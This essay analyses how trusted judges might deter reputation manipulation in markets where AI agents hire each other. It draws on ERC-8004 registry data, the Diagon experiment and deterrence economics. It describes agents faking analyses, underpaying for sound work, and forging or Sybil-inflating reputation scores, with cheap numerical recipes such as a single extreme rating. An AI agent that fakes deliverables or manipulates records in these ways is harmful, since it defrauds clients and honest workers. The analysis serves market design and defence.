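# Trusted judges for disputes between autonomous agents: how they deter reputation manipulation, and what trusting them requires

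## Agents that hire each other, and what a judge is for

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. It looks things up, writes and runs code, and calls on other services, which may include other agents. For example, an agent writing a market report can buy the statistics from a second agent that specialises in them, and pay without asking its owner. The idea predates language models. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists as one forerunner the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, in which a program announces a task, other programs bid for it, and the announcer picks the most suitable bidder. In the markets that people now propose, the two programs may belong to strangers, real money passes between them, and quite possibly no human looks at the result before the payment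 goes through.

When one agent hires another, the result is sometimes bad, or one side says it is. The two agents, or the marketplace where they meet, can name a trusted judge to decide whether the work met the agreement. That decision can move money, and it can also go into the histories that other agents consult before hiring. Since those histories bring in business, agents have a motive for reputation manipulation, which means raising one's own record or lowering another's by means other than the quality of work. A judge is supposed to make that unprofitable. Whether it does depends on how often the judge is right and on what everyone else has to believe about the judge.

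### How one agent hires another

The client is the agent that orders and pays for a task, and the worker is the agent that does it. Tomašev and his co-authors at Google DeepMind give a fairly complete account of the steps in hiring, though they describe a proposed framework, not a running system. The client advertises the task at a market hub, and workers bid for it. Agents built on language models can negotiate the terms in ordinary language before either side commits. The two then put their agreement into a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly) that carries out the terms automatically when their conditions are met. The contract pairs each performance requirement with a way of checking it and a penalty for breach. Tomašev and his co-authors also want it to protect the worker, for instance with compensation if the client cancels.

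The client then places the payment in escrow, where a third party or a program locks it until a stated condition is met. A contributor to the developers' forum thread on *ERC-8004*, a proposal for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, explains that the client does not trust the worker to do the job, and the worker does not trust the client to pay afterward. The worker may also have to put up a stake, a deposit it forfeits if misconduct is proven.

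The worker then delivers. In the DeepMind design, the job counts as successful unless the client objects within a set period and posts a bond matching the worker's stake. If nobody objects, the worker gets the money and a signed, dated receipt stating that it completed the task to specification. The receipt is added to the worker's reputation record, the stored history or score that other agents check before dealing with it.

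Clients need records as well. *Diagon* (2026) is a testbed in which AI agents post tasks, submit sealed bids and pay one another. Bidders can see the reputation of whoever posted the task, and the testbed measures the share of completed trades in which the client paid less than 95% of the winning bid.

This bookkeeping is of little use unless agents keep the same identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent with a bad history can otherwise return under a new name. The same weakness lets one actor pass off many identities, called Sybil identities, as separate parties. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry about Sybil identities in any market that distributes something per participant. In a reputation system, each participant receives a say in other agents' records.

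A payment between agents can go through flawlessly while the service it paid for is defective or never arrives. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) call this payment–service decoupling in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) places the most critical risks before a job, when the market decides which agents to believe, and after it, when the market decides whether to accept the result. A judge works after the job, but its decisions go into the record that the next client reads before hiring.

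### A job worth 100

Suppose the client works for a chain of shops and wants to know how last year's price changes affected sales. It offers 100 units of currency for an analysis: a table of estimates, the code that produced them, and a short written summary. Doing this properly costs the worker 40, mostly for computing time and data cleaning. Faking it costs almost nothing, because a language model can produce a plausible table and a confident summary without opening the sales files. The worker also has a good reputation record, which it expects to bring in 100 of extra profit from future clients who would go elsewhere if the record were bad.

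An honest worker makes a profit of 60 on the job. A worker that fakes the analysis and isn't caught makes close to 100, so it gains about 40 by cheating.

The client is also tempted to cheat, and has more to gain. It can receive a sound analysis and call it worthless. If its word is enough to trigger a refund, it keeps both the analysis and the 100, while the honest worker loses 40 and gets a bad mark on its record. An outsider can't tell the two situations apart, because in both a client complains and a worker protests.

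### What could settle the dispute

Tomašev and colleagues sort tasks by verifiability, meaning how hard and costly it is to check the outcome, and by subjectivity, meaning how much success depends on preference rather than fact. Disputes fall into three kinds along much the same lines.

Some disputes are about facts that a program can check, such as whether the file arrived before the deadline, whether it opens, and whether it has a row for every shop. Checking these takes only a timestamp and a few lines of code, and since the worker can run the same test before delivering, few of these disputes should arise between competent agents. But a faked analysis also passes the test, because an invented table has a row for every shop too.

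Other disputes concern results that can be recomputed. A third agent can rerun the analysis with the same sales data and code, then compare the results. Invented estimates will almost certainly fail to match. The rerun costs money, up to another 40 if the worker's code is useless and the third agent has to start from scratch. The client also has to let an outsider see the data. Two honest runs may differ if the method draws random samples or uses a language model, but the parties can allow for this by agreeing on a tolerance beforehand.

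The remaining disputes are about quality or interpretation. The parties may disagree about whether it was sensible for the worker to leave out the shops that closed in June, or whether "last year" meant the calendar year or the financial year. Running the code again will only reproduce the omission, so somebody has to read the agreement, look at the result and decide. The DeepMind paper gives designing a compelling logo as an example of a highly subjective task, and accepts that people will disagree over subjective work even when they have a precise scoring guide.

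Designers of agent markets have noticed the split. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* allows several kinds of independent check on a worker's output: parties with money at stake who rerun the job, cryptographic proofs of what a machine-learning model computed, reports from secure hardware, and "trusted judges".

A single job can produce all three kinds of dispute, and the parties have some control over which. If the contract requires closed shops to stay in the data, a program can detect their omission. Tomašev and colleagues turn this into a rule they call contract-first decomposition, which is to keep splitting a task until every piece has a check that someone can perform. This helps, but a client hires a specialist partly because it does not know beforehand which choices the analysis will involve. If the contract consists only of checkable items, the client pays for those items whether or not the analysis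 is useful.

How earlier disputes could have been settled also limits what a reputation record is worth. *AgentReputation* (2026) gives an invented example in which one agent has done 500 debugging jobs, 92% of them successful according to automated tests, and a rival has done fewer jobs but under expert review. The proposed system ranks the rival higher for a security audit. That seems right, because success on questions a program can answer is weak evidence of how an agent does on questions that need judgement.

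### Who counts as a judge

A judge is the party, human or AI, designated to decide whether a disputed result met the agreement. Its decision, called the verdict, takes effect whether or not the loser accepts it. The verdict releases or returns the escrow, changes a reputation record, or both.

Human commerce has long had such people. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which runs an arbitration centre, describes arbitration as a procedure that both parties must agree to begin and neither can leave on its own. Expert determination, described in WIPO's *What is Expert Determination?*, is an even closer parallel. The parties put one particular matter to an expert, whose answer binds them unless they agreed otherwise. Whether a delivered analysis is the one that was ordered is a matter of that sort.

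Agents can agree on a judge after a dispute has started, but it is unwise to count on this, because a worker that has faked its analysis has no reason to accept a competent judge. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that contracts for high-value commitments name the arbitrators and the standards of evidence at the outset, but cautions that this kind of recourse works only at human speed. An AI judge is attractive largely because it might work faster.

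Several other roles resemble the judge's, and the same software could fill more than one of them. A mediator helps the parties reach a settlement but, in WIPO's account, decides nothing, and either side may walk away. Language models already do this in experiments. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared language-model mediators with novice human ones in a simulated dispute between a buyer and a seller. Each participant had divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they mattered, and the mediator could see the division, which is the information needed to find a trade. A judge needs to know what the parties agreed to, not what each would settle for. A mediator is not much help against a worker who faked the job, since the worker can leave.

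An escrow holder keeps a payment until some condition is met, but something else has to determine whether it was met. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) makes this distinction well, though it was written for a company with its own settlement protocol to promote. It splits a transaction into six questions: whether the agent had permission to act, what it did, whether that satisfied the obligation, who caused any failure, what the loss was, and what consequence should follow. The judge answers the third question, and a contract may assign it the later ones as well.

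The same authors weigh a language model's opinion with receipts, test results and the views of human arbiters under fixed rules, and never let it settle anything alone. This is consistent with the definition of a judge. If a panel of checkers and a rule for combining their answers determine who gets paid, the panel and the rule together are the judge, and the language model on the panel is more like an expert witness.

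An auditor inspects work or procedures, whether or not there is a dispute, and reports what it found for others to act on. If a contract says that the auditor's report releases the escrow, the auditor becomes a judge. A rating service is less like a judge, because it condenses many jobs into a score. Under *ERC-8004*, clients post feedback on a scale from 0 to 100, and separate scoring services can do more complex aggregation. Such a service can discount a suspicious reviewer, but it does not find out whether the shop analysis was fake.

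The word "judge" is the most likely source of confusion, because machine-learning researchers have for some years used "LLM-as-a-judge" to mean a language model that scores other models' answers, often on a benchmark. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from models that score an answer in a single pass to agents that gather evidence, run the code or call a theorem prover before deciding. A market would want its judge to have those skills. But a benchmark has no client or worker, and no one loses money over a low score. In a contract dispute, both parties know that money depends on the judge's opinion, and one of them may be trying to mislead the judge.

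### Two hard cases

*ERC-8183*, a draft job standard for Ethereum (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), lets the client itself or a proof-checking program approve the work. Neither fits the definition of a judge neatly.

The client meets the definition of a judge so far, because it is a party designated by the contract and its decision moves the money. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) gives a rule for paid advice: a report may be evidence for a decision, "but it must not write its own answer key." In the shop analysis, this rule stops the worker from certifying its own table, but it does not stop the client from judging the dispute. Della Penna's marketplace example even lists the requester's acceptance among the outside evidence that can decide a worker's pay. That is a reasonable check on the worker, but it cannot settle a dispute between the two, because the client's complaint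 would also be the verdict, and the client is 100 better off for making it. The definition therefore needs a further condition, that the judge be someone other than the two parties. A client with the last word on its own order has a right of refusal and is not a judge. That arrangement can work, particularly if refusals appear in the client's own record, where the next bidder will see them.

The program has no interest in the outcome. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a client that deposits payment in a smart contract, a worker that submits a cryptographic proof of completion, and a contract that verifies the proof and pays. The paper calls the contract "the judge and the executioner", on the ground that agents cannot go to court. Their owners often can, but a sum of 100 would hardly justify it. "Executioner" is fair, but "judge" is more doubtful, because the program determines only whether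 a proof is valid. That settles whether the work met the agreement only if the agreement asked for nothing more than a valid proof. For the shop analysis, a proof could establish that the worker ran certain code on the client's data, which would expose the fake. It would not show whether the analysis should have included the shops that closed in June, and the contract would pay the worker even if the client objected to their absence. A proof checker is better thought of as a condition on the escrow, which removes the need to judge some disputes and does not help with the rest.

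## How reputations are manipulated when nobody settles disputes

Without a judge, participants can write whatever they choose in a reputation record. The worker in the shop analysis expects its good record to bring in 100 in future profit, which is more than it makes on the job. A few false entries that protect its record or draw clients from a rival can therefore be worth more to the worker than doing the job.

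### Five forms of manipulation

An agent or its owner can praise the agent through Sybil identities, which are accounts that pose as separate clients. A worker that has never finished a job can open twenty accounts, rate itself 100 from each, and look like a specialist with twenty happy clients. If the market requires proof of payment, the owner can also use the accounts to hire and pay the worker. The money, minus fees, moves between the owner's wallets, and each rating has a real payment behind it. These invented transactions are harder to spot than ratings without payments.

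A false complaint is a report that an agent knows to be untrue and that lowers a rival's record. The agent may never have dealt with the rival, or it may place a small order, receive sound work and falsely complain about it. In the second case the agent has to pay for the order, but its complaint looks just like an honest one. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) plan for such buyers in *AgentValve*. In their payment system, each complaint uses up some of the trust that agents have extended to one another, so a buyer who complained about everything could stop trade between honest agents.

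A client can also dispute good work to pay less for it, for instance by asking for 50 back on a sound shop analysis. The client wants money, and the damage to the worker's record is a side effect. Threatening a complaint may even be enough, because a worker whose future profit of 100 depends on its record does better to give up 50 than to take the bad mark.

A worker can collect easy successes and then cheat on a large job without any false entry in its record. Suppose it properly converts fifty files for 1 unit each and earns fifty good ratings. It then wins the shop analysis because of those ratings and fakes it. This works if the score counts every job equally, regardless of size or difficulty. Zhang and colleagues point out that a score also doesn't limit how much a client may risk by relying on it. Successfully faking a job worth 5,000 would easily make up for losing a record worth 100.

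The last form of manipulation is abandoning a bad record for a new identity. After the fake is discovered, the owner registers the worker again under another name. The owner then loses at most the price of registering and the better prospects an established agent has over a newcomer. Markets can increase that loss by treating newcomers with suspicion, but this also harms honest newcomers.

### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

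Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines three registries, each a contract on a blockchain. The Identity Registry gives every agent a number and a link to a file describing it, the Reputation Registry collects client feedback, and the Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work. The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and a few days later on two cheaper chains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in those two registries up to 13 May 2026, which came to 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

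Only 3% of these agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB and 15% on Base had a valid description that declared a service. Because there were few real clients, the data are better evidence of what the registries allow than of how a busy market would behave.

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions a score must meet before anyone can rely on it, and conclude that the average of the recorded feedback meets none of them.

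Commensurability means that the records in an average measure the same thing on the same scale. The 0-to-100 scale is only a convention, and reviewers label their numbers as they like. On Ethereum, some reviewers used the label "review" for marks out of 5 and others for marks out of 100. On Base, 730 records had an agent's revenue, often in the thousands, in the field that others used for a rating.

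Robustness means that a few hostile ratings cannot move the score very far. The contract accepts any number up to 10^38, positive or negative, and returns a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a forger can make the average *t* by posting one rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

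Enforcing a range of 0 to 100 would stop that trick, but an attacker could still lower an agent's average by submitting many zeros. If an agent has 20 ratings that average 95, one zero lowers the average only to 90.5, but 18 zeros lower it to 50. At the median price of a record on Base, 18 zeros cost about five cents.

Groundedness means that each record reflects a real dealing between reviewer and agent. On all three chains, at least 95% of the records gave neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent a payment of the type used by x402, a common protocol for payments between agents. Some of these reviewers may still have been clients who paid by other means or used a free service, but nobody can check whether they were.

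A reputation system is economically sound if manipulating a score costs more than it can bring in. The median record cost 5.5 US cents to post on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB and 0.27 cents on Base. One record was enough to lift the median rated agent above 90, the score that Xiong and colleagues took as a threshold for trust. Among agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median had received 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of posting one record. Both sums are small, but a forged record costs no more to post when the jobs are bigger.

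The standard's designers expected clients to choose whose feedback to count instead of relying on the raw average, and they expected outside services to rate the reviewers. Those services did not yet exist. The contract's only rule against self-praise bars an agent's owner or operator from rating it, and the owner can get around this by opening another wallet.

The registries also make it easy to leave a bad record behind. A single transaction on Ethereum registered as many as 182 agents. An owner may also be able to keep the same name and move to another chain, because each chain keeps its own feedback and only 629 agents declared that they were registered on more than one. Xiong and colleagues found no correlation between the BNB and Base scores of 159 agents rated on both chains. Identities can also be transferred, and feedback stays with the identity rather than the owner, so a cheat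 could presumably buy a good record.

### How many reviewers were Sybils

A new blockchain wallet needs coins to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send it the first ones. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first coins back to their source and treated reviewers with a common source as one possible campaign, even when they were on different chains. They then deleted the feedback of every flagged reviewer and counted the agents that had no feedback left. Their paper gives two slightly different counts, so the last row of the table shows ranges.

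| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left | 15.5–15.8% | 72.3–77.9% | 86.8–89.4% |

A shared source of coins is weak evidence by itself, because thousands of strangers may get their first coins from the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues do not report excluding exchange wallets, and they do not give an error rate. A platform might also pay the first fees for all its users. Something similar happened with identities on Base, where an account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

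The rule as described also misses some Sybils, because it ignores coins that come from a smart contract. One operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never did anything again. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for this pattern.

For some of the largest groups, the pattern of feedback is stronger evidence than the funding. On BNB, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all feedback on that chain. They wrote more than 6,000 of these in a single day, and nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. These reviewers are clearly not 20 independent clients, but it is less clear that they were helping anyone. Among BNB agents that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged records lowered the median score by about 10 points. This may have been an attack on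 those agents, but a script that gives nearly every agent a 70 would have the same effect.

The flagged feedback on Ethereum looks more like ordinary self-praise. There, 81% of the rated agents that offered a service had feedback from flagged reviewers. Where other feedback remained, deleting the flagged records lowered the median score by almost 16 points. On Base, about 55% of the rated agents had no description that a client could read, which makes it very unlikely that much of the feedback there was meant to win business.

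On Base, the rule flagged 713 of the 770 records that cite a payment, or 92.6%, the same share as among records with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a proof of payment is worthless if nobody verifies it. But they also traced 669 of the cited payments to real transfers, nearly all of them into one shared escrow contract, so roughly 600 of the flagged records must cite real payments. The data do not show whether the owners were paying themselves through escrow or the rule flagged records from genuine customers.

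The percentages are therefore better read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt than as the share who cheated. This is still a problem for clients, who cannot tell which of the remaining doubts are justified. Xiong and colleagues did not measure how such records affect clients' choices or losses.

The Validation Registry might have helped, since a judge's verdicts could be recorded there, but it had no confirmed deployment on a main network during the study. In a list updated in late April, Quicknode (2026) marked it as pending, with versions running only on test networks. When 0G Labs (2026) announced in July that the standard's contracts were live on its own chain, it named only the identity and reputation registries. It is unclear whether the Validation Registry has gone live anywhere since then. Agents have been registered anyway, and Zhang and colleagues put the number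 of agent identities at more than 550,000 by October.

### Underpayment in the Diagon market

The registries hold ratings but almost nothing about the work, so they cannot show how often clients cheat workers who did the job. Measuring that requires knowing how good the work was. In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) used their testbed Diagon to run a market whose tasks came with automatic tests. The tests gave the experimenters a score for each result, but the client had to judge the result for itself.

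The market had 25 agents, five from each of five model families: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and GPT. Every agent was both client and worker. In each round, it had to post two tasks, which ranged from software engineering to looking up flights, and could bid on other agents' tasks. The client chose a winning bid based on price, the bidder's record and the proposed approach. After inspecting the result, the client paid between half and all of the winning bid and kept the rest.

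The fraction the client paid went into both parties' records. Future bidders could see which clients were stingy, but a client who underpaid for sound work put the same bad entry in the worker's record as in its own.

In three runs of 24 rounds each, the agents completed 1,957 trades. About 42% ended in a dispute, which Liu and colleagues define as the client paying less than 95% of the bid. Most of these disputes were about work that had failed, but clients also underpaid for 14% of the 1,161 results that scored at least half marks on the tests. Those trades, about 160 in all, made up one dispute in five, and the rate did not fall as the agents gained experience and built up records.

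The 14% may overstate cheating, because "adequate" here includes work that passed only half of its tests. A client who pays 80% of the bid for a result that is 60% right has hardly cheated anyone. Only 5% of results that scored 90% or more ended in a dispute, and perfect work earned 98% of the bid on average.

Clients more often made the opposite error of overpaying for bad work. Results that failed completely still earned 59% of the bid on average, partly because clients had to pay at least half. If the shop analysis followed the same averages, a fake would earn the worker 59 at almost no cost, while a flawless analysis would earn 98 but cost 40 to produce, so the profits would be nearly the same. The minimum payment protects workers from greedy clients, but it leaves them almost no reason to do the work except to avoid losing future business.

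### Error or bad faith

A client that underpays for good work may have misjudged it, or may be acting in bad faith, knowing the work is good but wanting to keep the money. Both cases leave the same entry in the record and cost the worker the same amount, but they need different remedies. Better tests or a more capable model would reduce misjudgments, while a client acting in bad faith needs a reason to fear being found out.

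Some of the Diagon results suggest that clients made honest mistakes. They judged excellent work and obvious failures well but results in between poorly, as one would expect if they were trying to judge and found it difficult. The agents also ran on small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes. But a dishonest client would also target middling work, because a complaint about it is easier to defend.

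The effect of instructions is better evidence on whether greed causes most disputes. Liu and colleagues ran one market in which they told the agents to be honest and another in which they told them to be adversarial. The honest agents had more disputes, and their workers received less. Their explanation is that honest assessments of poor work lead to conflict. The adversarial agents mostly became reluctant to trade outside their own model family. If greed caused most disputes, one would expect the adversarial agents to have had more of them, but each instruction was tested in only one run.

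Other results could reflect either misjudgment or cheating. Clients running on GLM underpaid for 16.7% of adequate work, compared with 2.0% for those running on GPT. The choice of model therefore matters a good deal, but GLM could be assessing work poorly or underpaying on purpose. Clients with worse records were also more likely to underpay for adequate work, which suggests a habit but doesn't show whether they were misjudging or cheating. The clients' written reasons predict the payment very well, but they would match the amount paid whether they were sincere or invented.

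The data can show how often clients underpaid, and for what quality of work, but not why. One way to find out would be to have each model assess the same results twice, once as the client, who keeps whatever it doesn't pay, and once as an outsider with nothing to gain. Mistakes should appear in both assessments, so extra harshness in the client's would suggest bad faith.

An outsider of that sort could also settle the dispute, but Liu and colleagues report no condition that includes one. The closest is their comparison group, in which the test score determined the pay. Those agents did their own tasks, however, so they had no client to disagree with.

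### Which forms a judge could reach

A judge who inspects results is most useful against a client that disputes good work, because the judge decides whether the work met the agreement. The worker gets its money whether the client was mistaken or lying, and the worker's record stays clean if the market enters the verdict there instead of the client's opinion.

A judge can also address false complaints, provided the market keeps each complaint out of the record until the judge has upheld it. If a rival placed an order, the judge can examine what it received. A rival that never ordered has no agreement to show the judge, so its complaint fails. In the ERC-8004 registries, however, anyone except the agent's owner or operator can post a complaint directly to the record.

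A judge can act against a worker that builds its reputation on easy jobs only after the worker cheats. The fifty file conversions were honest work, and a judge would have approved every one. A judge could rule against the faked analysis, and the client could then get its payment back if the money is still in escrow. Whether the prospect of that ruling deters the worker from faking the analysis depends on how often the judge is right and how much the worker stands to lose.

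If the judge finds that the worker faked the analysis and enters this in the worker's record, the owner can get around the verdict by registering another agent the same afternoon. The judge of the next dispute sees an agreement and a result, neither of which shows who owned the earlier account.

Fake transactions never come before a judge, because the client and the worker have the same owner and neither complains. Sending some undisputed jobs to the judge at random might not help, since an agent can do good work for its own second account, and a judge can't tell from the work that the two accounts share an owner. A market therefore needs evidence of who controls the accounts, such as funding trails, or a design in which extra identities bring no extra influence.

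## How a verdict discourages manipulation

The prospect of a verdict discourages cheating only if a worker deciding how to do the job expects to earn less by faking the work than by doing it honestly, given the chance of a dispute and the judge's mistakes. Economists worked out this calculation for courts and fines, and it applies to agents with few changes.

### When honest work pays

Suppose clients dispute bad work with probability *d* and good work with probability *e*. In a dispute, the judge rules against the worker with probability *h*, the hit rate, if it cheated, and with probability *f*, the false-conviction rate, if it did the job properly. A worker saves *c* by cheating and loses *L* in total if the judge rules against it.

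A worker that cheats loses *d* × *h* × *L* on average. An honest worker also runs a risk, because a client may dispute good work and the judge may get it wrong, which costs *e* × *f* × *L* on average. Honest work pays when the gap between these losses is bigger than the saving from cheating:

(*d* × *h* − *e* × *f*) × *L* > *c*

In the shop analysis, *c* is 40. *L* is 200, because a convicted worker loses the payment of 100 and the 100 of future profit that its good record would have brought in.

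Suppose clients dispute half of all bad analyses and a tenth of the good ones, and the judge has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-conviction rate of 0.1. The left side is (0.45 − 0.01) × 200 = 88, which is above 40. Honest work earns the worker 58 on average, and a fake earns 10. Now suppose clients dispute half of all work, good or bad, and the judge has a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-conviction rate of 0.4. The left side falls to (0.30 − 0.20) × 200 = 20. Honest work earns 20 on average and a fake earns 40, so cheating pays even though the judge is right more often than not.

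Both the judge and the clients got worse in that comparison. The table separates the two effects by holding the share of bad work that clients dispute at half. An agent gains from cheating wherever the number is below 40.

| | Clients dispute 10% of good work | Clients dispute 50% of good work |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge (*h* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1) | 88 | 80 |
| Inaccurate judge (*h* = 0.6, *f* = 0.4) | 52 | 20 |

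An inaccurate judge can still deter a fake if clients complain mostly about bad work, but not if they complain about everything.

In the extreme case, the judge convicts guilty and innocent workers equally often, so *h* equals *f*. If clients also dispute good and bad work equally often, the left side is zero. The worker then faces the same expected loss whatever it does, and the fake still saves it 40. A judge who convicts everyone deters no more than one who convicts nobody, and a bigger penalty doesn't help, because it is multiplied by zero.

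If clients dispute half of the bad work and a tenth of the good, a judge who upholds every complaint deters the fake, with a left side of 80. But the clients then supply all the information, and once they notice that every complaint succeeds, they have little reason to keep leaving good work undisputed.

### What the judge's errors cost

Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the same condition for courts in *law, public enforcement of*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, but they assume that the guilty and the innocent are equally likely to come before the court. Then an extra percentage point of wrongful acquittals weakens deterrence exactly as much as an extra point of wrongful convictions. In a market where clients rarely dispute good work, wrongful convictions weaken deterrence less. With *d* at 0.5 and *e* at 0.1, the left side of the condition falls by 10 when the hit rate drops ten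 points, but by only 2 when the false-conviction rate rises ten points.

Wrongful acquittals and wrongful punishments both seem to weaken deterrence. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants chose whether to steal from one another, knowing how often the guilty would escape and the innocent would be punished. Both errors increased theft, and wrongful punishment had the larger effect. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to ordinary risk aversion, since it disappeared when they held the risk-adjusted expected benefit of stealing constant. An owner whose agents do thousands of small jobs should care less about risk than a laboratory participant does, because its bad luck averages out.

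A larger penalty, such as one taken from a stake that workers must post, cannot always make up for an inaccurate judge. In the bottom right cell of the table, *L* would have to exceed 400 to deter the fake but stay below 300 to keep honest workers in the market, so no penalty works. At 400, an honest worker would lose an average of 80 to false convictions on a job that earns it 60. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about courts, where mistaken convictions discourage people from useful activities. With the accurate judge and clients who dispute a tenth of good work, any *L* between about 91 and 6,000 would deter the fake and keep honest workers.

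The size of *L* also depends on how much a worker loses by having a bad record. Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping the value of the jobs that agents with little trust may take, so a conviction would shut the worker out of the largest ones. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes exclusions that get longer after repeated violations, or when the evidence is stronger. Basing the length on the strength of the evidence is attractive if the judge can tell how sure it is, because the heaviest losses would then fall less often on innocent workers.

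If the owner can register the worker again under a new name, *L* drops to the payment of 100. With the accurate judge, the left side is then 44, which is barely enough. If the payment has also left escrow, the owner has almost nothing to lose.

### Complaints about good work

A client with a sound analysis can dispute it anyway and hope for a mistake. It wins with probability *f* and recovers the price *p*. Otherwise the judge dismisses the complaint, and the client pays a penalty *k*. The false complaint loses money on average when

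*k* > *f* × *p* / (1 − *f*)

For a price of 100, the penalty has to be above about 11 if the false-conviction rate is 0.1, and above about 67 if it is 0.4. With no penalty, a client can gain from a false complaint and has nothing to lose, even if the judge is fairly accurate. So the share of good work that clients dispute isn't fixed. A judge who makes more mistakes attracts more false complaints, which moves the market from the left column of the table to the right. The penalty can be money or a mark in the client's own record, provided the mark costs the client that much in later business.

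*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) builds an escrow contract around the same expression. A buyer who complains puts down a deposit, and the seller can either give in or match it, in which case an arbiter decides the dispute. The winner gets its deposit back along with the payment in escrow, and the loser's deposit pays the arbiter.

The deposit has to be large enough that a seller who never delivered prefers to give in, and small enough that an honest seller prefers to fight. For a price of 100 and an arbiter who is wrong 10% of the time, the deposit can be anywhere from about 11 to 900. At an error rate of 40% the range shrinks to between 67 and 150, and at 50% no deposit works. Schwartzbach shows that a deposit equal to the price works whenever the arbiter is right more often than wrong. With that deposit, each honest choice beats the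 dishonest one by at least 80 if the error rate is 10%, but only by 20 if it is 40%.

### Filing fees and small claims

A filing fee differs from a penalty for losing because a client pays it even after winning. Suppose the judge charges 12 to hear any dispute. If the judge is accurate, a client that paid 100 for a faked analysis can expect to recover 90, so it pays the fee. On a job worth 10, it can expect to recover only 9, which is less than the fee, so it accepts the bad work. With this fee, a client that only wants its money back will not dispute a job worth less than about 13, and workers can cheat safely on such jobs.

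If only a paid dispute could put a bad entry in a worker's record, it would be easier to build a reputation on small jobs. A worker could get fifty good entries for converting files at 1 unit each without converting them.

Refunding the fee to clients who win makes a large difference. With an accurate judge, an honest client then pays the fee only one time in ten, so claims above about 1.3 become worth filing. With the inaccurate judge, who dismisses 40% of true complaints, a claim has to exceed 8. How well refundable fees protect small claims therefore depends on how reliably the judge recognises true complaints. Either the losing worker or the market would have to cover the refund.

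The market could also set the penalty as a share of the price. Under the formula, the accurate judge needs a penalty of about 11% of the price, whatever the size of the job. But 11% of the price of a very small job won't pay for the judge's minimum effort in reading the contract. Clients of the same worker could combine their claims, though someone would have to notice that clients who don't know each other have the same complaint.

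### Why few disputes need a hearing

The probability *d* is the share of bad jobs that clients would dispute, not the share of all jobs that reach the judge. If workers expect to lose money on a fake, they stop producing fakes, leaving little to dispute except honest mistakes and disagreements about the contract. If a false complaint also loses money, clients rarely file one. In Schwartzbach's contract, the seller delivers because it knows how a dispute would end, and rational parties never call the arbiter.

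When the loss is larger, fewer disputes are enough to deter fakes. With the accurate judge and *L* at 200, clients need to dispute just over 23% of fakes. If *L* were 1,000, under 6% would be enough. This is an old argument of the economist Gary Becker, which Polinsky and Shavell set out for fines. Raising the fine while checking less often keeps deterrence the same and saves money. But the higher *L* also increases the honest worker's expected loss from false convictions, from 2 to 10 per job, and Polinsky and Shavell add that very high fines are a poor choice when people dislike risk.

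If nobody has faked an analysis for a year, clients may also be tempted to stop checking because it seems like a waste of money. Once they stop, *d* falls and faking becomes profitable again. To prevent this, clients would have to keep inspecting a random share of results even when they find no fakes.

All of this depends on what workers believe about *d*, *h* and *f*, so an accurate judge whom they distrust may deter nobody.

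### What it costs to forge a verdict

Posting feedback in the open ERC-8004 registries costs almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues found that feedback there from suspected Sybil reviewers affected the displayed scores of 96% of rated agents on Base, 81% on BNB and 26% on Ethereum. If only a judge's verdict could put a bad mark on an agent's record, attacking a rival would be much more expensive.

To put such a mark on an honest worker's record, the attacker has to order real jobs and hope the judge makes a mistake. With a false-conviction rate of 0.1, the attacker can expect nine dismissals before its first success. At the shop analysis price, with a penalty of 12 per dismissal, those nine dismissals cost 108 in penalties and 900 for analyses it may not want. The inaccurate judge would make the attack far cheaper, since the attacker would fail only one and a half times on average before succeeding.

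Verdicts also make self-praise more expensive, though less dramatically. Twenty ratings on Base cost about five cents. To collect a favourable verdict instead, an owner can stage a dispute between two of its own accounts over a sound piece of work. If each hearing costs 12, twenty such verdicts cost 240, which is more than the 100 of future profit that a good record brings the worker.

Honest workers rarely get verdicts, however, so a record of verdicts alone would be almost empty for the agents clients most want to find. *Agent TCP/IP* (2025), a proposed system for transactions between agents, would count both dispute outcomes and deals completed without a dispute. Counting undisputed deals makes the record more useful, but it also lets agents inflate their records with invented transactions again.

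### Whether AI agents respond to penalties

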